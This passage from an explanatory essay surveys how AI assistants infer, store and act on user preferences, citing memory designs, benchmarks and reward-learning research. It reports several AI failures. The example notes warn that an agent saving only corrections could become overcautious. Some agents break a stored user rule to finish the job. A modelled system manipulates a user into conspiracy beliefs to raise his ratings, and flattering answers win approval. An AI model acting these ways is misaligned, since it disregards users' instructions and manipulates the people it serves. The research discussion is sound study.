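Codex relies more on repetition. OpenAI tells users that Codex can remember "stable preferences" and recurring workflows, and its memory-writing instructions leave out one-off impressions. The instructions also preserve the user's wording. *19 · Self-improvement*, a comparison of four agents' memory systems, explains that this helps a later reader distinguish what the user said from what the agent inferred, and that the user is more likely to trust and correct a phrase she recognises as her own.

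Anthropic instructs Claude Code to save a correction the first time a user makes it, if it would be useful in future conversations. Each note should begin with the rule, then give the user's reason and say when to apply it. Claude should also save confirmations, such as "yes, exactly", when the user approves of an approach that was not obvious. In one example, a programmer says that combining changes into one large submission was the right call, and Claude saves that as her preference for similar work.

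Confirmations matter because, as Anthropic warns, an agent that saves only corrections could become overcautious and drift away from approaches the user has already approved. It would have a long list of things to avoid and no record of the unusual choices that had worked. The calculation above has the same weakness if the assistant counts every time the user deletes a list but ignores every time she praises one, because it can then only grow more certain that she dislikes lists.

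Codex's instruction to wait for a pattern reduces the risk of storing an accident. In the example, the probability of an accident was 0.11 after one deletion and 0.002 after three. Claude Code is told to record a reason, which gives it a better chance of getting the scope right, although it may save a passing complaint. There is no obvious reason an assistant shouldn't do both, by keeping the reason from the first correction and treating the rule as tentative until the user repeats the correction.

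Even a carefully instructed agent can leave out the user's reason when it records a correction. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to stop summarising its work at the end of every response because he can read the diff, the display of what changed in the code. The example note records a preference for terse responses with no trailing summaries. It omits his reason and adds a general wish for terseness that he never expressed. If he later asked for an explanation of something that had no diff, the answer might be too short for his needs.

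Anthropic also tells users to turn a correction into a written rule in CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they retype a correction from last session. This is a reasonable compromise with the view that explicit instructions should come first, because making the correction shows users what they want, and they then write it down in a form they can check.

### Getting an agent to act on what it has stored

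An agent can remember a correction and still make the same mistake. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and built a system to prevent it. They called the system Trace in the first version of the work, released in June 2026.

The researchers took 32 long transcripts of one programmer's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases in which the programmer had corrected something the agent did. They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed its temporary files before finishing. They left the relevant preference out of each task's prompt and drew the memories only from the other 123 cases. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

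| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the written rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, compiled with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules did not help, so having too many rules to read was probably not the agents' main problem. Some repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the job. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap, because an agent can have access to a preference and still not comply with it.

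TellOnce tries to close the gap by turning a correction into a rule with a test attached. Suppose a user writes, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." A model first checks whether the message contains something worth keeping. It may use the recent conversation to work out what she is referring to, but it must take the requirement from her own words. It also sets the rule's scope, which here is the one project she mentioned. If her meaning or the scope remains unclear, TellOnce creates no active rule. Otherwise, it compares the new rule with existing rules and revises an old one where that makes more sense than adding another.

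Next, TellOnce writes a check, which for this rule compares the file before and after an edit. The check allows rewording the comment, but treats keeping the workaround while deleting the explanation as a violation. The system generates three to nine test cases, and a separate model call labels them without access to the expected answers. TellOnce uses the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every case. If it can't produce a reliable check, it keeps the rule as ordinary guidance.

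In later tasks, TellOnce shows the agent the rules that apply and runs their checks while the agent works. It can block an action or send a draft back for revision, up to three times for each message from the user. It also tells the agent to put the user's current instructions ahead of anything it has learned.

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process with simulated users who corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze the agents' memories and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from two benchmarks, ClawArena and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. This table gives the percentage of responses that violated at least one applicable preference. PGMem, another memory system, was the strongest competitor.

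| Model and benchmark | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

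TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in every row, and agents did the tasks about as well as with the other methods. But the improvement varied a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well on travel planning with PGMem as with TellOnce, and Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated a preference in more than two thirds of its ClawArena responses.

The checks also mattered more on ClawArena than on MemoryArena's travel-planning tasks. When GPT-5.6 Luna had all of TellOnce's rules as plain text, with no checks, its violation rate was 54.6 percent on ClawArena and 16.8 percent on MemoryArena. The full system reduced these rates to 34.7 and 13.6 percent. So in travel planning, most of the benefit came from writing down a good rule.

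The simulated users limit what these results can show. Each had a profile that set out its preferences and their conditions and exceptions, so every question about a preference's scope had a correct answer. Real users give misleading reasons, contradict themselves, and sometimes stop correcting an agent because it does not seem to listen. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simulated feedback cannot capture this variety, and that they tested changes to existing rules mainly in controlled conditions. The first experiment used real corrections, but they all came from one person.

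TellOnce also learns only from what users say. It learns nothing when a user deletes bullets from ten letters without comment, so in practice it is fairly close to the view that explicit instructions should come first.

### When a preference changes

A learned rule can be right for months and then go out of date. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* that an agent can only notice this if it gets feedback after it acts. Their framework, PAHF, lets an agent ask a clarifying question before acting if a request is ambiguous, and update its memory afterwards if the user corrects it.

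Suppose an agent has learned that a user's favourite drink is Coke, but she later comes to prefer Sprite. When she asks for her favourite drink, the agent finds Coke in its memory and brings her one without checking. It can't tell beforehand that her preference has changed, and if it gets no feedback afterwards, it can keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

Liang and colleagues state this as a theorem about an agent that does *T* tasks for a user whose preferences change *K* times. If the agent never uses feedback after acting, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T*. If it updates its memory after the first mistake following each change, the number grows only in proportion to *K*. Over a thousand tasks with three changes, the first agent could make hundreds of mistakes and the second about three.

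The proof assumes that the feedback reveals the correct action and that the agent asks questions only when it is uncertain. An agent that occasionally checked its old rules with the user could also notice a change, though it would have to interrupt her. The user must also be willing to complain, so the programmer who no longer needs every line of code explained would benefit from PAHF only if she said so.

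In the experiments, simulated users taught agents their preferences and then switched to new ones. On household tasks after the change, agents with no memory succeeded 44.8 percent of the time. Agents that could only ask beforehand succeeded 35.7 percent of the time, because they were too confident in their old notes to ask. Agents that learned only from feedback afterwards reached 68.3 percent, and those that did both reached 68.8 percent. In online shopping, asking beforehand did better than having no memory (56.0 against 27.0 percent), but learning from feedback afterwards did better still (66.9 percent), and doing both did best (70.3 percent).

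Feedback after acting can also correct a rule that is too broad. In one of their examples, an agent has learned that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She says that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, so the agent learns an exception it would not have asked about. Bringing the wrong drink does little harm, but a mistake in a client letter may reach the client before anyone corrects it.

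### Edits that have nothing to do with taste

People often edit a draft because it is wrong. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical encounters in which clinicians had edited notes drafted by an AI product. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For instance, a doctor might add a recent test result that the model never had. The edit is correct, but a model that learned to imitate it could start inventing test results.

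Jeong and colleagues found something like this when they trained three small models on simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. The models' summaries became more like clinicians' own but contained more unsupported claims. On a five-point scale of accuracy, one model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. These experiments changed the models' weights, but an assistant that keeps written memories could make a similar mistake by storing "the user likes test results included" and then making some up.

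An assistant can check whether a fact the user added appears in the material it had, but it is harder to tell whether a change of style reflects her taste. Jeong and colleagues asked experienced nurse practitioners which of 25 edits reflected a clinician's personal preference and which would improve notes for everyone. The three who judged each edit were unanimous on only 16, and the researchers' automatic labels matched the experts' verdict on 13.

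Users make other edits for the sake of a third party. A user might soften a letter because the client has just been bereaved, or remove the bullets because one client dislikes them. If all three letters in the example went to the same client, that client's taste would explain the deletions just as well as the user's own. Applying Bayes' rule would not reveal this, because the rule only compares the explanations the assistant has thought of. If the assistant had missed this one, its figure of 0.998 for a rule about client letters would be far too high.

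The assistant can reduce this risk by recording who each letter was for and applying the rule only to that client until the user makes the same edit in a letter to someone else. It could also ask her why she made the change. If it does neither, it may keep writing to all her clients in a way that suits only one of them.

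## The view that assistants must learn from behaviour users never explain

Users read and send most of the letters an assistant drafts without giving instructions or making edits. Some people think an assistant that learns nothing from those letters ignores most of its evidence. They would let it notice that a user has sent ten plain letters in a row, guess that she dislikes lists, leave lists out of later letters, and adjust if she reacts badly.

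### What people never say

People mostly use chatbots to get things done and don't talk about their tastes along the way. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for help polishing an email that happens to reveal what she likes to eat. She would never think of typing that into a settings page. In the Meta social media activity records behind a later benchmark, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), only about 5 percent of the signals were explicit, such as likes and comments. The rest were behaviour such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it.

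Giving people more controls doesn't help much, because few people use them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, even though they run surveys and offer buttons such as "Do not recommend". An assistant's settings page takes more effort to use than a button, since the user has to foresee what will matter and put it into words.

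People can also be wrong when they say what would help them. A user might ask for full detail in every report, then reply to each one with "so what's the main point?" Her replies show more clearly than her instruction that she would be better off with a summary at the top.

An assistant that refuses to infer a user's preferences still has to choose a style for her letter. If she has never mentioned bullets, it will use its developers' default style, which is also a guess about what she wants, but one that takes no account of her. I find it hard to see why that guess should be more respectful than one based on her own letters.

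### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put instructions, corrections and silence on one scale. They were writing about robots that learn a reward function, which is a numerical score for how good each course of action is for the person. They treat whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and give the probability of each choice as:

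exp(β × value of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β (beta) measures how reliably someone's choices follow what she values. If β is 0, she picks at random. As β grows, she picks the best option more often, approaching every time. Suppose a user would be one unit better off deleting the bullets than leaving them, even after counting the effort of deleting them. She deletes them 50 percent of the time if β is 0, 73 percent if it is 1, and 99 percent if it is 5.

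The assistant uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's values from the choice. First it needs to know what each option would mean for its own behaviour. Jeon and colleagues use the example of switching a robot off. If the person had done nothing, the robot would have carried on, so she must have preferred it to stop. The robot should conclude that what it was about to do was worse than standing still. A chatbot could draw a similar conclusion when a user presses "stop" halfway through its answer.

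A user who gives an instruction chooses it over other things they could have said. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay put. The same reasoning helps with the bullet points, because the user typed "no bullet points in this letter" when "no bullet points" would have been shorter. The extra words suggest that she meant to limit the request, so this approach can support a cautious reading as well as a bold one.

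The assistant combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind of signal. This assumes that the signals are independent given the user's preferences. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same formula to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

Jeon and colleagues also point out that the kind of feedback someone chooses is itself evidence. A user who deletes bullets by hand for the tenth time could have typed a rule instead. She may not think the matter is worth a sentence, or she may not know that typing one would make a difference. In the second case, the assistant has misjudged what options she thought she had.

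### Getting the options or β wrong

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts. She never notices a cheaper packet that has more peanuts but dull wrapping. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

In their simulations, wrong assumptions about the options often did no harm, and some kinds cancelled out on average. The results were worst when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to her and also didn't know about some of the options she did have. In the extreme case, the robot moved strongly towards the opposite of her true preference.

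Suppose a user approves an assistant's draft letters on her phone, in an app that lets her send a letter but not edit it. She can't stand the bullet points in the drafts, but the letters have to go out. If the assistant thinks she could have deleted the bullet points, it will treat every letter she sends as evidence that she likes them.

An assistant can also know the options and misjudge β. If the user prefers either prose or bullets by one unit, a single deletion of bullets favours prose by 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and by 148 to 1 when β is 5. An assistant that assumes 5 when the truth is 1 will be almost certain after one deletion that she prefers prose, although if she preferred bullets she would still delete them by mistake about a quarter of the time.

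Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. If someone chooses perfectly, her true preferences remain among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the robot assumes. But if she makes a mistake, a robot that assumes a higher β will treat that mistake as exponentially less likely under her true preferences. They therefore advise choosing a lower β when in doubt.

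They also advise fitting β separately for each kind of feedback, since some kinds are harder to give than others. In their experiments, people first gave feedback about a goal the robot already knew, which showed how noisy that feedback was. Fitting β this way helped even when people's mistakes were systematic and didn't fit the formula. By the same reasoning, an assistant should assign a much lower β when a user sends a draft unchanged than when they rewrite a paragraph.

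### What silence is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that someone who dislikes bullets accepts a plain draft 90 percent of the time, and someone with no preference accepts it 80 percent of the time. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the user dislikes bullets by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. A deletion multiplies them by 8, based on the earlier probabilities of 0.8 for someone who dislikes bullets and 0.1 for someone with no preference. This table starts from even odds.

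| Evidence | Odds that she dislikes bullets | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One plain draft accepted | 1.125 to 1 | 0.53 |
| Ten plain drafts accepted | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| One deletion | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| One deletion and ten acceptances | 26 to 1 | 0.96 |

It takes eighteen acceptances to outweigh one deletion. But a busy user might produce that many in a week with no effort, so people who favour inference reasonably say that acceptances without comment add up to meaningful evidence.

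Evidence from accepted drafts adds up faster for some conclusions than for others. Suppose someone who likes bullets would accept a plain draft only 60 percent of the time. Ten acceptances then favour indifference over liking bullets by about 18 to 1. They are fairly good evidence that she doesn't miss the bullets, but much weaker evidence that she dislikes them. On that basis, the assistant can keep writing her client letters in prose, but it has far less reason to store "the user dislikes lists".

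The multiplication also assumes that each acceptance is fresh evidence. During a hectic month when she sends whatever the assistant gives her, she might accept 95 percent of drafts whether she dislikes bullets or doesn't care about them. Each acceptance would then multiply the odds by 1, so even a hundred acceptances would leave the odds unchanged.

The assistant could learn faster by leaving the bullets in her next internal memo. As the earlier calculation showed, her reaction to one such memo can remove much of the doubt about whether she dislikes bullets everywhere, whereas her accepting a memo in plain prose would multiply the odds that she does by only 1.125. She may have to fix the memo, which seems a minor inconvenience, but the same mistake could be much too serious to risk in a letter to a bereaved client.

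Putting everything on one scale has a deeper problem. Suppose she has told the assistant to use bullets, and it treats her instruction as evidence worth 1,000 to 1. By the arithmetic above, fifty-nine silent acceptances of plain drafts would be enough to cancel it. They shouldn't be, for the same reason the decorator should paint the hall green. Her instruction is a decision as well as information, and the formula doesn't represent her authority to decide. People who favour inference can accept this and use the formula only to interpret her instructions and fill the gaps between them, and I think they should.

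### How well models infer preferences

The case for inference also depends on how well models can infer preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test called PrefEval. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, chosen so that an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user says she doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms: a direct statement, a choice among options the assistant offered, and a remark made in a conversation about something else. The researchers put unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

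Most of the models tested followed even directly stated preferences less than 10 percent of the time after ten exchanges. On restaurant questions, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised GPT-4o's rate from 7 to 98 percent and o3's from 71 to 100. After 300 exchanges, o3 managed 5 percent without the reminder and 43 percent with it. These models are old now, but the result counts against the view that assistants simply need users to state more of their preferences. The models could usually apply a recent preference when something prompted them to look for it, but most didn't do so without the reminder.

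*PersonaMem-v2* tests inference more directly. It has 1,000 invented users with over 20,000 preferences, most of which they reveal only in passing. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, answered 37 to 48 percent of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score 25 percent on the multiple-choice version, which has four options per question. Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to reason about the clues rather than to find them.

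Accuracy was 48.9 percent when a preference fitted the stereotype of someone with the user's background, 41.6 percent when it was neutral, and 33.0 percent when it went against the stereotype. So the models were partly guessing what people like her usually want. This guessing weakens the argument that inference treats her as an individual, and it does the most harm to users with unusual tastes, for whom a general default also works worst. The models did worse still, at 17.5 percent, when they had to tell someone else's preferences from the user's own. An assistant with that weakness could easily mistake one client's dislike of bullet points for hers.

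Training helped. Jiang and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to summarise each user in at most about 2,000 tokens of ordinary text. The model read the user's history in chunks and rewrote the summary after each one, without knowing what the user would ask later. It scored 55 percent on the multiple-choice questions, ahead of GPT-5. A user could also read and correct the summary, as with CIPHER's descriptions.

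*PersonaMem-v3*, from August 2026, pools over a million real, anonymised events from Meta's platforms and resamples them into 200 users. It then uses GPT-5.5 to build the rest of each user's digital life around those events. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 53.4. The spread between tasks is more interesting than the overall scores. This table gives the lowest and highest scores across eight combinations of model and memory.

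| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a user's instruction about what to show in her feed | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Answer after her preference has changed or lapsed | 56.9 | 79.7 |
| Answer a question where an unstated motive matters | 41.9 | 65.5 |
| Rank posts by what she will engage with next | 25.2 | 35.3 |
| Recommend posts that suit an unstated motive | 5.8 | 24.2 |

All three feed tasks score models on how near the top they rank the right posts. Models scored two to three times as high when doing what a user had asked as when predicting what she would engage with. The comparison isn't quite fair, since predicting someone's next click is hard for anybody. The "unstated motives" are also a model's inferences from the user's activity, so a low score there may only mean that two models disagreed about her. Newer models may do better. Still, these results are poor support for letting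 an assistant act on guesses about why a user does things. Finding out how often deployed assistants guess right about real people would require an audit of what they have stored.

Designers may learn more from how Jiang and colleagues built the benchmark than from its scores. They never infer a dislike from one skipped post, because the user may have been busy or scrolling fast. An explicit action that supports a preference earns one point and an implicit one earns half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, so it takes 20 explicit actions or 100 implicit ones. They chose these figures by trial and error for one dataset, but an assistant with a similar rule would not decide that a user dislikes lists after ten letters in which the user said nothing about them.

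### Passing and lasting tastes

An assistant that learns from behaviour has to decide how quickly to forget what it has learned. If it forgets slowly, it will go on explaining code to someone who stopped needing that a year ago, but if it forgets quickly, one week when the user is in a hurry will override what it learned before.

*Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) describes a method that tracks five aspects of style: tone, emotion, length, formality and information density. For each, the system keeps a sliding average over the last few exchanges, which reacts quickly, and an exponential average, which reacts slowly because it keeps most of its old value and adds a little of the newest observation. It blends the two averages and converts the result into a plain instruction in the prompt, such as a request for a humorous tone and a brief answer.

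Suppose replies have long scored 0.8 for length on a scale from 0 to 1, then drop to 0.2 when the user has a busy spell. Suppose also that the sliding average covers five exchanges, the exponential average keeps 90 percent of its old value at each exchange, and the blend weights the two averages equally.

| Short replies so far | Sliding average | Exponential average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
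| 1 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

One short reply barely moves the blend, but twenty move it almost all the way. After five, the two averages are far apart. Sun and colleagues adjust this gap for how variable the scores are and treat it as a sign that something has changed. When the adjusted gap passes a threshold, the system can rewrite the prompt or reorganise its memory.

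The gap shows that something has changed but not whether the change will last. A busy week and a permanent change of taste look the same for the first five replies. The user could settle the question by saying "I'm in a rush today".

A more serious flaw is that the method measures length and information density from the assistant's own replies. If the assistant starts out long-winded and the user puts up with it, the averages will be taken as a preference for long answers, and the assistant will then be prompted to write more of them. Sun and colleagues' test would not have caught this. They added their method to existing memory systems and report better answers to questions about long conversations, but they scored the answers by overlap with reference answers and did not check whether users got the style they wanted.

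This kind of averaging probably suits some preferences better than others. Xu and colleagues separate behavioural preferences, such as tone and style of reasoning, which are often stable across tasks, from topical ones, which depend more on context. A slow average makes sense for how formal a user likes her letters, but an assistant that tracks her interest in mortgages the same way will keep recommending lenders after she has bought the house.

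### When people choose what they don't want

So far the assistant's problem has been working out what a user's choices mean. Recommender systems, which select the posts and videos people see, have done this for years, and their record suggests that the choices themselves can mislead.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. She may want the host to refill it, or she may hope he will take it away. They model a person as having an impulsive "system 1", which takes the next item whenever it appeals, and a considered "system 2", which decides what is worth the person's time. They treat only system 2's preferences as what the person really wants.

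In their model, *q* is the chance after each item that she still has something to gain from more, and *p* is the chance that an item leads her to take the next one without thinking. On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gets another *p*/(1 − *p*) that she doesn't want. If *q* is 0.8, she wants five on average. Suppose each item she wants is worth 3 to her, and the time any item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. She then gains 2 from each item she wants and loses 1 on each that she doesn't.

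| *p* | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 24, if she came | −9, so she stays away |

If a platform measures only how much a user views, it will seem to be serving her better and better until she deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make her happy. It still fails because it treats what she does as what she wants, the same mistake critics expect from an assistant that learns from behaviour.

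Milli and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings normally vary. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24) than the recent tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

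These effects are modest and were measured at one point in time, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The results don't show that behaviour is worthless as evidence, because for most tweets the ranking did about as well as sorting by recency, or a little better. It did worse on the subject most likely to provoke people.

The audit also gives some support to the claim that stated preferences can be bad for people. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The new feed showed less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much as before towards the other. Whether this was bad for users depends on what one thinks a feed is for. The re-ranking also had only about twenty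 tweets per person to choose from, so there may have been few civil ones from opponents to keep.

For an assistant, the objection applies to some habits much more than others. People rarely delete bullet points on impulse and regret it later. But someone who keeps asking for gadget recommendations at midnight may not want an assistant to remember her as a keen shopper. People may also approve of a flattering answer at the time, which matters more if a company then trains its model on that approval.

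### Whether better models of behaviour are enough

People who favour inference can reply that the platforms used a bad model of behaviour, and that a better one would allow for impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues largely agree, and suggest several ways to build one. A platform can survey a few users and check whether more engagement goes with more satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. The platform can also check whether people come back, since returning is a more considered decision than watching the next video. Milli and colleagues mention a method that uses passive engagement only as far as it predicts what users say they want.

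An assistant could make similar distinctions. Sending a letter is weaker evidence of what a user wants than reusing it as a template a month later or coming back to redo it an hour later.

I think this reply is right, but it leaves a role for explicit statements. In the model above, a user who views fourteen items may have wanted five of them and gained 1, or wanted all fourteen and gained 28. Her visit is the same length either way. Return visits help, but she would return in both cases, since both leave her better off than staying away. The surest way to tell the cases apart is to ask her, for instance in a survey, which means relying on an explicit statement.

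So a better model reduces how much users have to say, but they still have to say something. An assistant might occasionally ask, "Did the last few letters read the way you wanted?" If the user says yes nineteen times out of twenty, the assistant can put more weight on her silence about the next hundred letters. If she says she has wanted to complain since March, the assistant has been drawing the wrong conclusion from every letter she has sent since then.

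## The view that inference alone should not create a lasting preference

After a user deletes the bullets from a third client letter, people who hold this view would let the assistant leave them out of the next one. But they want it to ask before it stores a rule, with something like, "You've taken the bullets out of three client letters. Should I leave them out of client letters from now on?" If the user says yes, the assistant stores the rule. If she says no, it drops the idea, and if she ignores the question, it keeps guessing for each letter.

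### What the rule allows

The strong form of the rule allows an assistant to act on a guess in the current task, but to store it as a standing preference only after the user confirms it. A standing preference is one the assistant applies to later work without reconsidering it. The assistant may note an unconfirmed guess as a candidate so that it remembers to ask. The user has less to do than under the view that explicit instructions should come first, because the assistant notices the pattern and puts it into words, and she only has to judge it.

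Under the weak form, independent evidence can take the place of her answer. Evidence is independent if it would probably have been different had the guess been wrong, and if the assistant didn't produce it by acting on the guess. If she deletes bullets from an internal memo, that counts towards a general dislike of them, but her accepting ten letters that the assistant wrote without bullets counts for very little.

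The strictness of the weak form depends on how much evidence counts as enough. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026), which tests assistants for recruiters, sets a high standard for the human reviewers who label its data. To conclude that a recruiter relaxed a particular requirement after candidates turned her down, they must cite decisions that support that specific change. A rejection isn't enough, nor is the order of events. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) is more lenient. In its method, a model generates a guess, refines it over several sessions and then verifies it. In one example, a user looks for a compact rental car and later for a one-star hotel, and the model accepts "budget-friendly and simple interactions" as a stable preference without anyone asking the user, although someone who was short of money that month would have made the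 same choices.

Both forms also have a loophole. An assistant that can search old conversations could make the same guess every time it drafts a letter, which would affect the user in much the same way as a stored rule. Defenders can correctly reply that a fresh guess, unlike a stored rule, takes account of whatever she has said since, but this helps only if she has said something relevant.

### The argument from notice

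A user can't object to a stored rule she doesn't know about. *Promptile* (2026), which describes a tool for reusing parts of old prompts, observes that many personalisation systems work mainly in the background and show users little of what they store or how they use it. Qwen's coding assistant, for instance, "quietly saves" preferences and feedback after each conversation. Users may not even have chosen to turn memory on. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), memory in the company's coding assistant changed from opt-in to on by default in March 2026.

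This argument has two premises: the change matters enough that the user would want a chance to object, and she is unlikely to discover it herself. Both are plausible if the assistant has decided that she doesn't want bad news in her summaries, but neither is very plausible if it has started writing shorter paragraphs.

Even where both premises hold, they support telling her about the change but not requiring her permission. The assistant could add a line under the draft: "I left out the bullets because you removed them from earlier letters. Undo?" This would notify her without requiring an answer. The strong form also assumes that people don't read such lines, or that the change is serious enough to need their agreement in advance.

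### How a stored guess can seem to confirm itself

Once the assistant has stored the note "the user dislikes lists", it writes without lists. The user accepts most of what it writes, and the assistant may take her acceptance as further evidence for the note.

This view's first premise is that a stored guess affects later output, sometimes even when it is irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a lively home full of people and asks what to buy for a moody cat. The memory made words such as "reunion" and "lively", which otherwise had almost no chance of appearing in the answer, much more likely.

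The second premise, that the assistant misreads her acceptance, is less secure. In the earlier illustration, each plain draft she accepted multiplied the odds of a dislike by only 1.125. By the same figures, each refusal halves them. If she has no preference, she will typically accept eight drafts out of ten and refuse two. Together, these responses multiply the odds of a dislike by about 0.64 (1.125⁸ × 0.5²), so an assistant that correctly weighs both acceptances and refusals becomes slightly less sure of its wrong guess.

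An inferred preference can reinforce itself when a system counts evidence badly, for example by adding a point for each acceptance and ignoring refusals, or by treating its own use of a memory as evidence that the memory is correct. According to *Most AI products fake personalization. We built the version that actually remembers*, a vendor's description of its memory product, retrieving an entry refreshes its "last reinforced" date, so frequently retrieved entries survive longer. A guess about how a user likes her letters written would be retrieved, and so refreshed, for every letter, whether or not it was right.

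A system can also be designed to respond to the user's reactions. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "closed loop" in which the system selects stored preferences for an answer, scores the user's next message as a reward, and uses that reward to adjust its future selections. This could correct a bad guess if she complains. If she doesn't, how well the loop works depends on how accurately the system guesses what her silence means.

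### When the assistant shapes the preference

An assistant may also change a user's taste by acting on a guess about it, a possibility the argument has so far left out. If it guesses that she dislikes bullet points and writes her letters without them for a year, she might come to find them ugly. The guess would then be true, partly because the assistant acted on it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) studied the equivalent problem in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They simulated a user who saw five items at a time and whose interest in each rose slightly if she clicked on it and fell slightly if she didn't. Under every method of choosing items except random selection, both what she saw and what interested her most soon narrowed to the same five items. The narrowing was faster when the system knew her current interests exactly than when it had to infer them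 from her clicks. Random selection also pushed her interests to extremes, though slowly.

The simulation assumes that exposure changes interest, and the researchers acknowledge that experiments on real people have produced conflicting results. If the assumption holds for a writing assistant, the obvious precaution is to keep introducing things the user hasn't already seen many times, as the researchers suggest for recommenders.

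Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for when it can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. The usual mathematical model of an agent choosing actions over time uses a single reward function to score every action. They extend this model so that the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state" (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the agent's actions can alter.

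In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want them, and he rates the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure at +100. If the system tries to maximize the total of the ratings he gives at each step, then over any period longer than two steps its best plan is to convert him. Bob ends up satisfied, but his earlier self would have objected to being converted.

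Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for such a system.

| Aim | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Those of the person he ends up as | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those of the person he was at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the person he would have become without the system | Cannot help him improve on that course, and can still influence him badly |
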